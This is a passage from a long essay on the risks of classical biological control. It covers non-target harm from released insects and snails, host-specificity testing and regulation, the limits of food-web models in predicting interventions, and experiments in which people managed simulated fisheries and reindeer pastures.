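Practitioners have become more selective, and the number of introductions has fallen every decade since the 1970s. A growing share of the released insects have become established and helped to control their pests, with more than half becoming established in the 1990s. However, the BIOCAT database records how well each insect controlled its pest, not the harm it did to other species, so estimates of harm have to come from other sources.

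### Harm from insects released against weeds

The best figures on harm concern the biological control of weeds. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, counted 512 agents released against weeds by May 2012 and searched the literature for attacks on other plants. They graded each case on a five-step scale, adapted from one that New Zealand's regulators use to judge new organisms. They counted only the top three grades as significant, because the lower two don't involve harm to the plant's population.

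| Worst recorded effect on other plants | What the grade means | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | No known attack | 469 |
| Minimal | Occasional feeding, with few young surviving | 33 |
| Minor | Seasonal feeding on under half the plants, which recover | 6 |
| Moderate, major or massive | From reduced reproduction across a population to loss of the species | 4 |

The four agents in the last row, 0.8 per cent of the total, are the cactus moth *Cactoblastis* and three beetles that attack thistles. None of the 512 agents had more than a minimal effect on a crop.

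Some of the 512 agents never established. Suckling and Sforza cite an establishment rate of 61 per cent for weed agents. At that rate, about 310 established, and the share of those with significant effects rises to 1.3 per cent, which is still low.

*How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) found more attacks, probably because it also used theses, unpublished reports and researchers' recollections. Of 457 agents first released by 2008, 60 (13.1 per cent) had attacked other plants in the field. In some cases, insects that had eaten all the weed fed on unrelated plants nearby for a few days or weeks and then died out. In others, they spread to the weed's relatives but could not persist there without the weed. In about a third of cases, the agent could live on the other plant indefinitely, and these cases are the most likely to reduce a native population.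 Hinz and colleagues judged that two of the deliberately released agents, both thistle weevils, could do so. They treated the cactus moth separately because nobody released it in Florida.

The proportion of agents that attacked plants other than their targets fell from 18.2 per cent of those released by 1960 to 9.9 per cent of those released between 1991 and 2008. That fall narrowly misses statistical significance, but the fall in agents causing lasting attacks, from 12 per cent to 1 per cent, is significant. Part of the improvement may not be real, because recent agents have had less time to attack other plants and researchers have had less time to notice.

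### Whether researchers have missed much of the harm

The ecologists Simberloff and Stiling argued in *How Risky is Biological Control?* (1996) that a low count of harmful releases may only reflect a lack of follow-up studies. They wrote that monitoring was scarcest far from the release site, and that discovering damage usually took "a remarkable concatenation of events". Introduced species can also spread and evolve after monitoring ends.

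The gap is widest for agents that attack insects. Many of these are parasitoids, insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it. Hawkins and Marino (1997), in *The colonization of native phytophagous insects in North America by exotic parasitoids*, checked host records for 313 parasitoid species introduced to North America. About 50 of them (16 per cent) had been found in at least one native insect species. The six biological and ecological traits they tested were of almost no use in predicting which ones.

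A record from a native insect may mean only that someone once reared a foreign wasp from a native caterpillar, which does not establish harm. But few people rear native caterpillars to see what emerges, so the true share could easily be higher than 16 per cent.

Practitioners replied with field studies. Hoddle (2004), in *The Strength of Biological Control in the Battle against Invasive Pests*, described several that had looked for harm and found little. In the north-eastern United States, two introduced wasps can kill the caterpillars of a native white butterfly in the laboratory, but researchers concluded that they did not threaten it in the wild. In New Zealand, an introduced wasp attacks two native butterflies in the wild, but probably not often enough to have greatly affected their numbers. Hoddle conceded that a lack of evidence of harm does not prove there was none, and called for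 more such studies. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to assume until those studies are done.

Suckling and Sforza thought it unlikely that many serious declines had escaped notice. That assumption is fair for plants, which stay in place and have been mapped by botanists for centuries, but weak for native flies and moths, which hardly anyone counts.

Frank and McCoy (2007), in *The risk of classical biological control in Florida*, reviewed all 60 agents that had established in the state, 24 of which could potentially attack native species. Judging species by species, they estimated that fewer than ten had probably changed the numbers of some other species, and fewer than four had done so substantially. They found no documented case of a substantial effect, so the gap between the documented and estimated rates of substantial harm could be as large as three agents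 in 60, or 5 per cent.

The newest regional survey has the same weakness. *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* lists about 200 foreign insects and other arthropods that have established in Latin America and the Caribbean after people introduced them to fight pests. Only one, the harlequin ladybird, has a record of harm there. Native ladybirds declined in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia after it arrived. According to the survey, many programmes had no follow-up studies, and smaller effects probably went unnoticed.

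There is reasonably good evidence that about 1 per cent of agents released against weeds cause serious harm to other species. Nobody has a reliable rate for agents that attack insects. The true rate is probably higher than the published cases suggest, and could plausibly be a few per cent.

### The rosy wolfsnail

The worst outcomes mostly involve generalists released decades ago with little or no testing, often on islands. Vertebrates make up a tiny share of control agents, but they include the cane toad, the mongoose and the mosquitofish. Practitioners in early programmes often preferred generalist insects too, and according to Hoddle, some planned for these agents to eat native insects as an alternative to the target pest.

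The rosy wolfsnail, from the south-eastern United States, hunts other snails by following their slime trails. Officials brought it to Hawaii in 1955 to control the giant African snail, which eats crops and garden plants. Hawaii's own snails had evolved without such a predator, and they were far smaller than the giant African snail and so easier to eat.

A slide from the University of Maryland's *How Risky is Biological Control?* states that about 800 species of snail evolved in the Hawaiian islands and that 50 to 75 per cent of the native land snails are now extinct. The wolfsnail cannot have caused all these extinctions, because rats, forest clearance and shell collectors had been destroying the snails long before it was introduced in 1955. But it could reach snails in surviving forest, and it does not depend on any one species for food, so it can keep hunting a rare species until none are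 left.

In 1991 a scientist on Oahu collected the last 11 known snails of the species *Achatinella fuscobasis*. Parolari (2026), in *En 1991, un científico recogió los últimos 11 caracoles de una especie*, reports that a conservation programme has since bred more than a thousand in captivity. Thirty-three years after the collection, conservationists put 50 of them in the forest. They released the snails inside walls that keep predators out, according to ECOticias' *A Hawaiian tree snail vanished from the wild* (2026).

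French Polynesia imported the wolfsnail in the 1970s, and it wiped out many of the islands' native *Partula* tree snails in the wild. Zoos had kept some species alive. *500 snails mailed to Tahiti to reclaim their natural habitat* (Bassi, 2026) describes a recent shipment from the Detroit Zoo. According to Goodlede, a website that summarised the article, an international programme has returned 11 *Partula* species to the wild and released more than 17,000 snails. Their survival depends on continued predator control. Conservationists can keep the wolfsnail out of a small enclosure, but they have no practical way to remove it from a whole island.

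### A thistle weevil, a parasitic fly and the cactus moth

A narrower diet is safer only if it excludes species native to the place of release. The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* eats thistles, and its larvae destroy the seeds inside the flower heads. Entomologists released this European insect in the United States in 1969 to control musk thistle and other foreign thistles that were spreading over grazing land. It cut musk thistle's seed production by more than 90 per cent in some places.

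North America also has many native thistles. According to Hinz and colleagues, researchers assessing the weevil in the 1960s tested only one native species of *Cirsium*, the main group of native thistles, and checked only whether adults would feed on it. Surveys in Europe had already found the weevil breeding on several groups of thistles. After its release it reduced local populations of Platte thistle, a sparse native of the Great Plains. Population models predict that it would also hasten the extinction of Pitcher's thistle, which the United States and Canada list as threatened. Suckling and Sforza add that native flies whose young eat thistle seeds have declined where the weevil eats the seeds first.

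Hoddle, like Suckling and Sforza, considers this harm predictable. All three blame the values of the 1960s, when the people in charge cared about crops and grazing land and gave little weight to native thistles. On this account, the attack on them was closer to an accepted side effect than an unforeseen one, although the researchers underestimated its extent. A better laboratory method would not have stopped the release unless the people in charge had also valued native thistles.

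From the early 1900s, entomologists released the fly *Compsilura concinnata* in North America against the gypsy moth and the browntail moth, whose caterpillars were stripping the forests. The fly's larvae develop inside caterpillars and kill them. The fly has several generations a year, but gypsy moth caterpillars are around for only a few weeks, so the later generations need other hosts. Van Driesche, in *How predictable are the host ranges of parasitoids?*, uses it as an example of a generalist, with about 200 host species in many families.

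No one formally tested the fly's host range before its release. In 2000, about ninety years after the first releases, Boettner and colleagues published a study of its effects on three native silk moths. Hoddle, a defender of biological control, accepts that the study showed an introduced parasitoid had reduced native insects. Nobody knows how many less conspicuous moths the fly affected in that time.

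The cactus moth had been safe in Australia, which has no native cacti. In 1957 people released it in the Caribbean to control native cacti they regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, either on its own or in nursery plants from the Dominican Republic, and it threatens native prickly pears there, including the critically endangered *Opuntia spinosissima*. Suckling and Sforza gave its effect on that species their only "massive" grade. The moth has also been moving towards the south-western United States and Mexico, which have many more native cacti. Its effect there may vary by species, since some cacti resist the moth and a survey on Nevis and St Kitts, 50 years after its release, found that none had gone extinct.

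Like Heimpel and Cock, Hoddle does not count the moth's damage in the United States against biological control. That rule is sensible for judging American practitioners, but it leaves out the most serious result of the Caribbean release. Hinz and colleagues write that people should have anticipated the moth's spread to the United States and, in hindsight, should not have brought it to the Caribbean.

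### How researchers test host specificity

*Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* describes the usual stages of a modern programme, and the reviews of weed control give more detail on the tests.

1. Researchers identify where the pest came from, as precisely as they can.
2. They search there for its natural enemies, record what else these eat in the wild, and take the promising ones to a quarantine laboratory under permit.
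3. They choose the species to test. For weed agents they start with the weed's closest relatives and work outwards to more distant ones, because insects tend to eat related plants. They add crops and threatened native species where these might be at risk.
4. They offer each test species to the agent, sometimes alone and sometimes beside the pest. They record whether the agent feeds or lays eggs on it, and whether the young can complete their development.
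5. Regulators review the results. If they approve the agent, its promoters breed it in large numbers and release it.

Hinz and colleagues divide the history of biological weed control into three periods. Until 1960, researchers either did no tests or checked only that the agent would not attack crops. From 1961 to 1990, they tested more of the weed's relatives, but mostly those from its home region. Since about 1990, they have also regularly tested plants native to the place of release, which are the ones most at risk.

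Test results still need interpretation, because a caged insect may accept food that it would ignore in the wild. South African researchers faced this problem with three beetles they wanted to release against foreign nightshades. In the laboratory, the beetles developed on aubergines and several native nightshades. In their home range, however, they had never been a pest of aubergines, even where the two occurred together. The researchers relied on this field evidence and released the beetles. One species now heavily damages its target weed, and by 2019 it had been reported attacking aubergines only once, in a private vegetable patch.

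Tests can also give false reassurance. In New Zealand, practitioners tested a moth for controlling gorse from one source but released a mixture from two, and the moths from the second source had a different diet. The country now allows releases only from tested sources. A result from one country may also not hold in another. In Australian tests, a wasp that attacks the citrus leafminer seemed to accept no other host, but Frank and McCoy report that in Florida it once attacked a native mahogany pest related to the leafminer.

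Insect-eating agents are harder to test than plant-eating ones. A region may have thousands of native insects, many of them difficult to breed and some without names, and researchers have no simple rule for predicting which ones a parasitoid will accept as hosts. Host tests also cannot detect indirect effects. Americans released two fly species against spotted knapweed, a foreign weed. The flies live only on knapweed, but deer mice eat their larvae and gather where the larvae are plentiful. Researchers dispute whether the extra food has harmed other species by increasing the number of mice. Hoddle points out that an early study showed only that the mice moved towards the food.

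### The rules that now apply

Governments regulated agents used against weeds before those used against insects. In their American guide *Assessing Host Ranges for Parasitoids and Predators Used for Classical Biological Control* (2004), Van Driesche and Reardon note that the law had for decades required some estimate of the harm that weed agents might do to other species, largely because a plant-eating insect could become a crop pest. Frank and McCoy wrote in 2007 that tests for such harm had seldom if ever been a condition of releasing insect-eating agents until about ten years earlier. *Biological control of invading species*, a 2000 article in *Science*, explained that American regulators were relying on old laws against agricultural pests. These laws gave native invertebrates very little protection, because an agent such as a fly that killed wild silk moths did not threaten farming.

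Several countries have since broadened their rules. Australia passed a Biological Control Act in 1984, and South Africa passed an Environment Conservation Act in 1989. In the 1990s, American agencies began applying the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 to these releases. A 1996 New Zealand law requires regulators to consider the benefits and harm they expect from a new organism. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization issued a voluntary code of conduct that same year and an international standard in 2005.

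The rules also address the mistake made with the cactus moth. A Technical Advisory Group with representatives from the United States, Canada and Mexico considers whether a proposed weed-control agent could cross a border and attack plants on the other side. But requirements vary widely between countries. *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* reports that many countries in Latin America and the Caribbean lack the trained staff and money to assess risks before a release or study the effects afterwards.

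### Whether newer agents are more specific

*Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity* (van Driesche and Hoddle, 2016) provides the best evidence that practice has changed for insect-eating agents. Van Driesche and Hoddle looked up the known hosts of 158 parasitoid species introduced between 1985 and 2015 and sorted the parasitoids by how closely related their hosts were.

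| Range of known hosts | Introduced 1985–94 | Introduced 1995–2004 | Introduced 2005–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| One genus (a group of closely related species) | 21% | 27% | 60% |
| A whole family or more | 50% | 40% | 12% |

The remaining parasitoids fell between these levels or had too few records to classify. The share with hosts in a single genus or species rose from 22 per cent to 68 per cent, and most of the increase came in the last decade.

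Some of that increase may reflect shorter records. Researchers usually discover a parasitoid's additional hosts over many years, so a species introduced in 2010 may look more specialised than it is. Shorter records are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because practitioners were also testing more and deliberately choosing agents with fewer hosts. The comparison covers diet and does not measure how much harm the parasitoids did.

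### Benefits, harm and the value of testing

Most of the successful programmes brought large benefits. Suckling and Sforza cite an estimate that the major American weed programmes of the twentieth century were worth more than $180 million a year after research costs, mainly because landowners spent less on herbicides. The estimate covers only the major programmes and leaves out harm to native plants such as thistles. But a ban on biological control would also have caused harm, from the weeds themselves and from the chemicals used in its place.

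The record suggests that testing can preserve most of this benefit while avoiding much of the harm. Hinz and colleagues found 62 cases in which a weed-control agent attacked other plants that nobody could have predicted it would attack from the evidence available before release. In 58 of these cases, nobody had tested the plants. In the other four, researchers had tested the plant and wrongly judged it safe, but none of these mistakes led to significant harm.

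That count slightly understates how often the tests failed. Before Canada released the thistle weevil *Larinus* in 1990, researchers tested it on five native thistles and concluded that it was unlikely to attack native species. It later attacked several, including Pitcher's thistle. Hinz and colleagues class this harm as predictable because European surveys had found the weevil on a range of thistles, so they do not include it among the four failures.

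Stricter regulation and the shorter history of recent releases also make it hard to say how much of the decline in harm better tests explain. But regulators depend on test results to decide what to refuse, and most cases of lasting damage involve agents that researchers had tested poorly or not at all, such as Queensland's toads. Serious harm has been uncommon among specialist agents that researchers tested on the native species at risk. Testing before release matters because practitioners cannot control how an animal spreads or evolves afterward.

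## Why adding or removing a species is hard to predict

A host test measures a direct effect, such as whether an agent will eat or breed on a particular species. Farmers and conservation managers also need to know the size at which each population will settle years later, after the change has spread through the food web. Ecologists have had the mathematics for this since the 1980s, and it shows why the answer can stay uncertain even when they know exactly which species eat which.

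### The community matrix

Ecologists start with a table called the community matrix. It has a row and a column for each species, and each entry gives the direct effect that a small increase in the column's species has on the growth of the row's species. If ants eat beetles, the effect of ants on beetles is negative and the effect of beetles on ants, as food, is positive. The diagonal entries describe how each species slows its own growth through crowding. Several related tables share this name, and *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations* (Novak, Yeakel and colleagues, 2016) shows that a simple rescaling connects them. The version below gives effects on growth per individual.

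Let *r* be the list of growth rates that the species would have if they were all very scarce, *A* the community matrix and *x* the list of population sizes. The populations stop changing when

*r* + *A* *x* = 0, and therefore *x* = −*A*⁻¹ *r*.

A press perturbation, such as a new predator that stays, permanently changes *r* by some amount *s*. The populations then settle at sizes that differ from the old ones by −*A*⁻¹ *s*, where *A*⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix *A*. A single entry of the inverse can depend on every entry of *A*, so a mistake about how strongly ants affect beetles can make the forecast wrong for a species that eats neither.

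### An example with beetles, ants and toads

The numbers in this example are invented. Beetles (*B*) grow at the rate

*B*(2 − *B* − 0.5*P* − 0.1*T*),

and ants (*P*), which eat beetles among other things, grow at the rate

*P*(1 − *P* + 0.2*B* − *pT*).

*T* is the number of toads. They eat so many kinds of food that their numbers do not depend on beetles or ants. The 0.1 is their direct effect on beetles, and *p* is their direct effect on ants, which nobody has measured. Setting the growth of both insects to zero and solving gives the long-run change in beetles for each unit of toads:

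d*B*/d*T* = −(0.1 − 0.5*p*)/1.1.

The 0.1 stands for the beetles that toads eat, and the 0.5*p* for the beetles that survive because toads ate the ants that would have killed them. The 1.1 comes from a feedback loop between beetles and ants. Extra beetles feed extra ants, which remove a tenth of the extra beetles (0.2 × 0.5). That loss leaves slightly fewer ants, which spares a hundredth of the extra beetles, and so on. The series 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 − … adds up to 1/1.1. In a larger food web, the inverse adds up the effects along every path between two species, however long.

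| | Beetles | Ants |
|---|---|---|
| No toads | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| One unit of toads, *p* = 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| One unit of toads, *p* = 0.4 | 1.45 | 0.89 |

In both cases with toads, each species eats the same prey, but the toads reduce the beetles in one case and increase them in the other. The effect changes direction at *p* = 0.2, so an ecologist who estimated *p* at 0.2, correct to within a factor of two, could not say whether the toads would help or harm the cane. Biologists have suggested that toads protected Queensland's beetles by eating ants, but they inferred this and did not measure it.

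The apparent effect of the toads also depends on when the beetles are counted. If *p* is 0.4, the toads start eating beetles at once, but the ants take time to decline. Beetles therefore dip to about 1.34 before rising past their old level to 1.45. An entomologist who counted them during the dip would wrongly conclude that the toads were reducing the beetle population in the long run.

The effect on the beetles also depends on the number of toads. With *p* still at 0.4, each added unit of toads raises beetle numbers by 0.09 until the ants die out at about 3.3 units. The toads then have no ants left to remove, and each further unit lowers beetle numbers by 0.1. Liang (2026), in *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics*, proves a general version of this for equations of the same form, called generalised Lotka–Volterra equations. However strongly someone intervenes on one species,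 the changes in all the others stay in fixed proportion to one another until a species dies out or a new one enters. The proportions then change, because a lost species no longer passes effects along.

### How often the direction is uncertain

In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis asked what ecologists could predict about a press if they knew each direct interaction only to within a factor of ten. The long-run outcome was so indeterminate that he often could not tell whether a species would increase or decrease, or which interactions would have the largest effects. Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, note that in this and later analyses, forecasts of the direction of change could be right as little as half the time.

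More precise measurements help, but the precision needed rises quickly with the number of species. Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, used simulated webs and webs based on field data. Ecologists needed very good estimates of interaction strength even in webs with only about 25 pairwise interactions, fewer than the 28 possible among eight species. Poor estimates still gave better predictions, on average, than knowing only whether each interaction was positive or negative.

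Indirect effects can be strong enough that a predator increases the numbers of its prey. Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009), in *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, calculated the inverse for nine unusually well-measured webs, from a Scottish estuary, an English stream and seven soils. In 40 per cent of the links between a predator and its prey, the predator's net effect on the prey was positive. This can happen when the predator also eats a stronger competitor of the prey. It was more likely where the predator's direct effect was weak.

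These are calculations from estimated interaction strengths, and nobody removed the predators to check them. By Yodzis's own argument, errors in the estimates could have reversed some of the signs. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that an animal will control a pest because its stomach is full of that pest. Stomach contents were the main scientific evidence for introducing the cane toad.

They also found that in seven of the nine webs, a change to a species with many links had smaller effects on the rest of the web than a change to a species with few, probably because effects along the many paths partly cancelled out. This doesn't show that adding a generalist such as the cane toad is safe, because the calculation dealt with small changes to species already present and assumed that prey always benefits the animal that eats it. Toads kill their predators, so anyone who had added them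 to a standard food web model as one more kind of frog would have wrongly predicted more monitor lizards.

### Strong effects that are easier to predict

Some ecologists think these results are too pessimistic, because many come from webs in which modellers assigned interaction strengths arbitrarily. In nature, most interactions are weak and a few are very strong. An indirect effect is roughly the product of the direct effects along its path, so a single weak link can make it negligible.

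Iles and Novak tested this with model webs that began with 10 to 60 species, in which body size determined how strongly species affected one another. They then introduced errors of up to tenfold in those strengths and counted how many predicted effects still had the right direction. Forecasts were less accurate in larger webs, as before, but they remained better than chance and improved as species became more densely linked. In complex webs, getting just the strongest 5 per cent of interactions right greatly improved the forecasts. However, ecologists usually find that large webs are sparsely linked, and for those the forecasts were only slightly better than chance. Iles and Novak suggest that field surveys may miss many weak links, in which case real webs would be more predictable than they appear.

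In a related study, *Simple prediction of interaction strengths in complex food webs*, Berlow, Dunne and colleagues removed species one at a time from 600 model webs. They could predict the effect on another species well from the biomass of both species and the body mass of the removed one. Both studies assume that body size governs how species interact, which may not hold for the animals that matter most. Sea otters, for example, burn energy much faster than their size would suggest. Yet their effect on kelp, through the sea urchins they eat, is positive along a great length of coast.

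Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013), in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, developed a way to identify which parts of a food web need the most careful measurement, so ecologists don't have to measure everything equally well.

Ben Raymond and colleagues, including Dana Bergstrom from the dispute over Macquarie Island's cats, modelled the eradication of the island's rabbits, rats and mice. They used a qualitative model, which specifies whether each interaction between species is positive or negative but not how strong it is. Some of its results were consistent despite great uncertainty about the interactions, according to ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project*. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight* reported that the modelling supported people's expectations of the project's benefits.

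The vegetation did recover, which was easy to predict once the animals eating it were gone. The model was more useful for identifying a side effect that managers might have overlooked. Without the rabbits and rodents, redpolls and starlings, two foreign birds that had reached the island on their own, might multiply and affect invertebrates and plants. Raymond and colleagues proposed using such results to prepare contingency plans, which the earlier removal of the cats had lacked.

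The toads' worst harm was also a strong direct effect. People could have foreseen it without inverting a matrix, by asking what would happen to an Australian predator that ate a toad. Better mathematics cannot make up for a link that the modeller has not thought of. Iles and Novak cite a 2008 paper on this problem, for which Daniel Doak and colleagues asked experienced field ecologists about surprises in their own work. Most had seen at least one large population change caused by a process they had not suspected.

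### Ensembles of ecosystem models

Many sets of interaction strengths can fit the same observations, so some modellers build an ensemble, a large collection of models that all fit, instead of looking for a single best one. They then check how many of the models predict the same result from an intervention. In the toad example, an ensemble might contain values of *p* spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.4. A third of its models would predict fewer beetles and two-thirds would predict more.

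In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024), Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues tested the approach on real organisms. They used records from 110 laboratory microcosms, each with three to five species of single-celled water creatures that other researchers had counted daily for 19 days. For each microcosm, they found 500 generalised Lotka–Volterra models that fitted the counts about equally well. Such a model has 15 numbers to estimate for three species and 35 for five.

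The ensembles forecast poorly. Botelho and colleagues fitted models to the first 18 days and forecast the last, but none of the 50 best models for any microcosm predicted every species to within 25 per cent. They then simulated a sustained reduction of one species and called the forecast for another species clear if at least 85 per cent of the models agreed on the direction of change. By that standard, 91 per cent of the forecasts were ambiguous. The models agreed on the type of relationship between two species, such as competition or predation, in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

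The title of their paper claims more than the test establishes. Nobody reduced a species in the real microcosms, so the test shows that the models disagreed, but not how often the majority was wrong. Botelho and colleagues also followed the simulated changes for only three days, which is too short to reveal the long-run response. And fewer than 20 counts of an undisturbed community reveal little about how it would respond to a disturbance. Managers in the field, though, usually have even less data and far more species to consider.

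Modellers can narrow an ensemble by discarding models of ecosystems that could not exist. *Beyond data* (2025) does this for four interacting species, keeping only models that fit the data and allow all four to survive together and recover from a small disturbance. These requirements are sensible for an ecosystem that has lasted a long time, but they could exclude the right model for one that is already changing, as Lake Victoria was. The data were also simulated, with nine observations per species. Botelho and colleagues warn that tests on simulated data can make a method look better than it is, because modellers often generate the data with the same equations they then fit.

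The choice of equations is a separate source of error. *Structural model sensitivity alters predictions and affects management decision-making ability* (Holt, Dwyer and Lester, 2025) found that the way modellers represent a system can change both the predictions and the decisions that managers base on them. An ensemble of models with the same structure will not reveal this effect, however large the ensemble is.

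Some features of an ecosystem's response are easier to predict than whether each species will increase or decline. *Linear response in generalized Lotka-Volterra systems with a finite number of species* (Katayama and Ito, 2026) derives limits on how fast a small disturbance can grow at first and how rapidly populations can oscillate. The limits held in all 232 food web models tested, whereas standard formulas that treat the interactions as random tended to underestimate the early growth. A manager could use such limits to judge how strong the first reaction might be, but not to predict which species would gain from a permanent change.

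A study led by Matthew Adams concluded that models can help managers choose what to do despite the models' uncertainty, according to ACEMS, an Australian research centre for mathematics and statistics. This is reasonable, since a manager choosing between two actions needs to know which is better, not exactly what each will do. More worryingly, *The Forecast Trap* (2022) uses examples from fisheries to show that choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts can lead to worse results. Fish stocks or earnings fall while the manager grows more confident, because the observations keep matching the model. The paper recommends keeping a broader set of models.

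On current evidence, an ensemble of ecosystem models is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. If the models disagree widely, managers do not know enough to act irreversibly. Agreement is a less reliable guide, because the models may all leave out the same link between species.

### Why the Aral Sea was easier

The size of the Aral Sea was much simpler to predict. Its water balance has one unknown, the area of the lake, so the matrix has a single entry and inverting it is ordinary division. Less river water always means a smaller lake. If a planner's figure for net evaporation had been 10 per cent too high, the forecast area would have been about 9 per cent too small, but no error of that sort could have changed the forecast from shrinkage to growth.

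Changes among the Aral Sea's species were harder to predict, as the failed fish introductions showed. But experts did foresee the largest change, the loss of the native fish to rising salinity, because salinity affected the fish directly and strongly.

The Soviet planners therefore had less excuse for misjudging the lake's size than the Queensland entomologists had for misjudging the toads' effect on beetles. The Bureau's staff could not have calculated whether toads would reduce greybacks with the methods available in 1935, so they needed a trial to find out.

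### Trials, monitoring and animals that breed

When people cannot calculate the direction of an effect, they can make a small change, watch what happens and reverse it if necessary. The theory supports this approach and explains what makes a trial informative.

A trial has to last until the populations settle. Yodzis warned that short-term observations of a press, or sustained disturbance, are not useful for estimating its long-term effects. In the example, beetle numbers dip before they rise, so a short trial could show only the dip. The trial also has to include the species that pass the effects along. A pen holding only toads and greybacks would have missed any effects passed along by ants.

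A small trial that meets these conditions can reveal a good deal about a large intervention. According to Liang's result, managers can calculate the proportions in which populations respond by measuring them at two equilibria, such as before a change and after they have settled again, without knowing the strength of every interaction. This holds only while no species disappears, and real species do not follow the equations exactly, so managers would still have to increase the change in steps and keep counting the populations.

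A trial with a breeding animal does not stay small. After Mungomery released his first toads, their reproduction determined the size of the experiment, and they would have kept spreading while anyone waited for the populations to settle. In Lake Victoria, the damage from Nile perch became visible only long after it was too late to remove them. Monitoring can still detect such damage and may help people protect what is left, but by then they can no longer stop the introduction.

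The released animal can also change the interactions that the trial measured. Cane toads evolved to travel faster, and monitor lizards began refusing to eat them. These changes altered the matrix entries after the release, so even perfect measurements from 1935 would have gone out of date.

Sterile animals or an escape-proof enclosure would keep a trial reversible, but sterile animals die out before a lasting population can form, and an enclosure leaves out most of the food web. Irrigation has less of this problem because engineers can open a canal in stages and measure the river below it. The Soviet government had decades to do this, although each new stage also brought people who depended on the water, which made the canals harder to close.

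If a biological control agent must breed to be useful, researchers have to learn most of what they need to know about it before they release it. This is the theoretical case for host tests and for choosing agents with very narrow diets. An insect that can live only on its target has few direct links to other species, and researchers can measure most of those links in quarantine, before deciding whether to release it.

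## People and AI agents managing simulated ecosystems

When many people manage the same simulated ecosystem, researchers can sometimes calculate the best possible result and compare each player's result with it. These ecosystems are far simpler than a real food web, so unpredictability is usually not the reason players do badly.

### Tanaland

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner put students in charge of Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa simulated on a computer. According to *The Logic of Failure* (2011), a set of slides about Dörner's book of the same name, the players had dictatorial powers and were told to improve the people's wellbeing. They could review and change their policies six times over ten simulated years.

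They improved the food supply with artificial fertiliser and provided more medical care. More children were born, fewer people died and life expectancy rose. Everything went well for the first three sessions, but famine typically broke out around the 88th month.

The early improvements helped to cause the famine, because a growing population needs more food every year. As a hypothetical example, suppose fertiliser raises the harvest once by 25 per cent and the population then grows by 3 per cent a year. The extra food runs out in the eighth year. Until then, a player who checks only current living conditions at each review sees only success.

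Tanaland is better as an illustration than as a measurement. Dörner tested only a small group of students, too few to establish how the occasional successful player differed from the rest. He also wrote the rules linking food, births and deaths, so the timing of the famine depended on his program. The study did not show whether experienced managers would have done better.

### Moxnes's fishery and reindeer experiments

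Erling Moxnes, a Norwegian researcher, tested people who managed fisheries for a living. He gave each player exclusive rights to a simulated fish stock, so no rival could take the fish they left behind. He did this to rule out the usual explanation for overfishing, the tragedy of the commons, in which each boat owner sharing a stock keeps the whole profit from an extra catch but bears only part of the loss.

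In 1998, Moxnes published the fishery experiment as *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*. Eighty-three people, most of them from Norway's fishing sector, each managed the same simulated, previously unfished stock alone. On average, they built up 60 per cent too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. *The Tragedy of Overshoots*, a later paper by Moxnes that compares overshoots in several fields, reports that the players who overbuilt most also depleted the fish most.

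Moxnes explains such overshoots by comparing them to filling a glass through a funnel. Someone who turns off the tap when the glass is full will overfill it, because there is still water in the funnel. A fishing fleet is like the funnel, since boats go on catching fish for years after their owners buy them. Moxnes found that the players' choices were consistent with a simple rule of buying more boats as long as profits were growing. When they should have stopped, their profits were large and still rising, while their information about fish growth was uncertain.

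In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes describes an experiment in which 48 people set reindeer quotas for a simulated district of northern Norway over 12 years. Earlier herds had badly overgrazed the lichen that reindeer eat, and the players had to earn the highest possible income over the long run. All of them kept too many reindeer. Their average income was worth 342 million kroner, 29 per cent of what the best policy would have earned, and half the players earned less than a tenth of that optimum. The task was feasible, since the best player came within 7 per cent of the optimum.

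Moxnes concluded that most players had a static picture of the pasture, in which the amount of lichen depends directly on the present number of reindeer. In fact, lichen recovers only if it grows faster than the reindeer eat it. Another invented example shows why this matters. Let *L* be the lichen as a percentage of the most the land can hold, and suppose its yearly growth is

0.2 × *L* × (1 − *L*/100).

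When *L* is 20, the lichen grows by 3.2 units a year. If the herd eats 5 units a year and a player removes a fifth of the animals, grazing falls to 4 units and the lichen still declines. A player who expects a smaller herd to mean more lichen may then decide that the cut was pointless. A much deeper cut would let the lichen recover. Once *L* reached 50, the lichen would grow by 5 units a year, enough to feed the original herd indefinitely.

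Half the players received exact figures for how fast the lichen regrew at each level. They earned an average of 509 million kroner, compared with 175 million for the rest, but still achieved only 43 per cent of the optimum. A separate explanation of how the lichen system worked had no significant effect. Moxnes thought players used the figures to adjust a quota they already had in mind, without working out what the figures implied.

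Professional experience did not prevent overinvestment in the fishery. It is harder to tell from the experiment whether experience helped at all, because most players came from the industry and there was no comparable group of novices. People who work in an established fishery also get little practice deciding when to stop expanding a new one. Similarly, the Queensland Bureau's entomologists had long experience with cane beetles but had never released toads before.

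Moxnes (2023), in *Challenges for sustainability*, blamed overinvestment and depletion on a habit of waiting to see what happens. That habit is dangerous when a system responds slowly, as the Aral Sea did. But misperception cannot fully explain the Soviet decision, because Soviet planners accepted the loss of the sea as a side effect.

### Language models in a shared fishery

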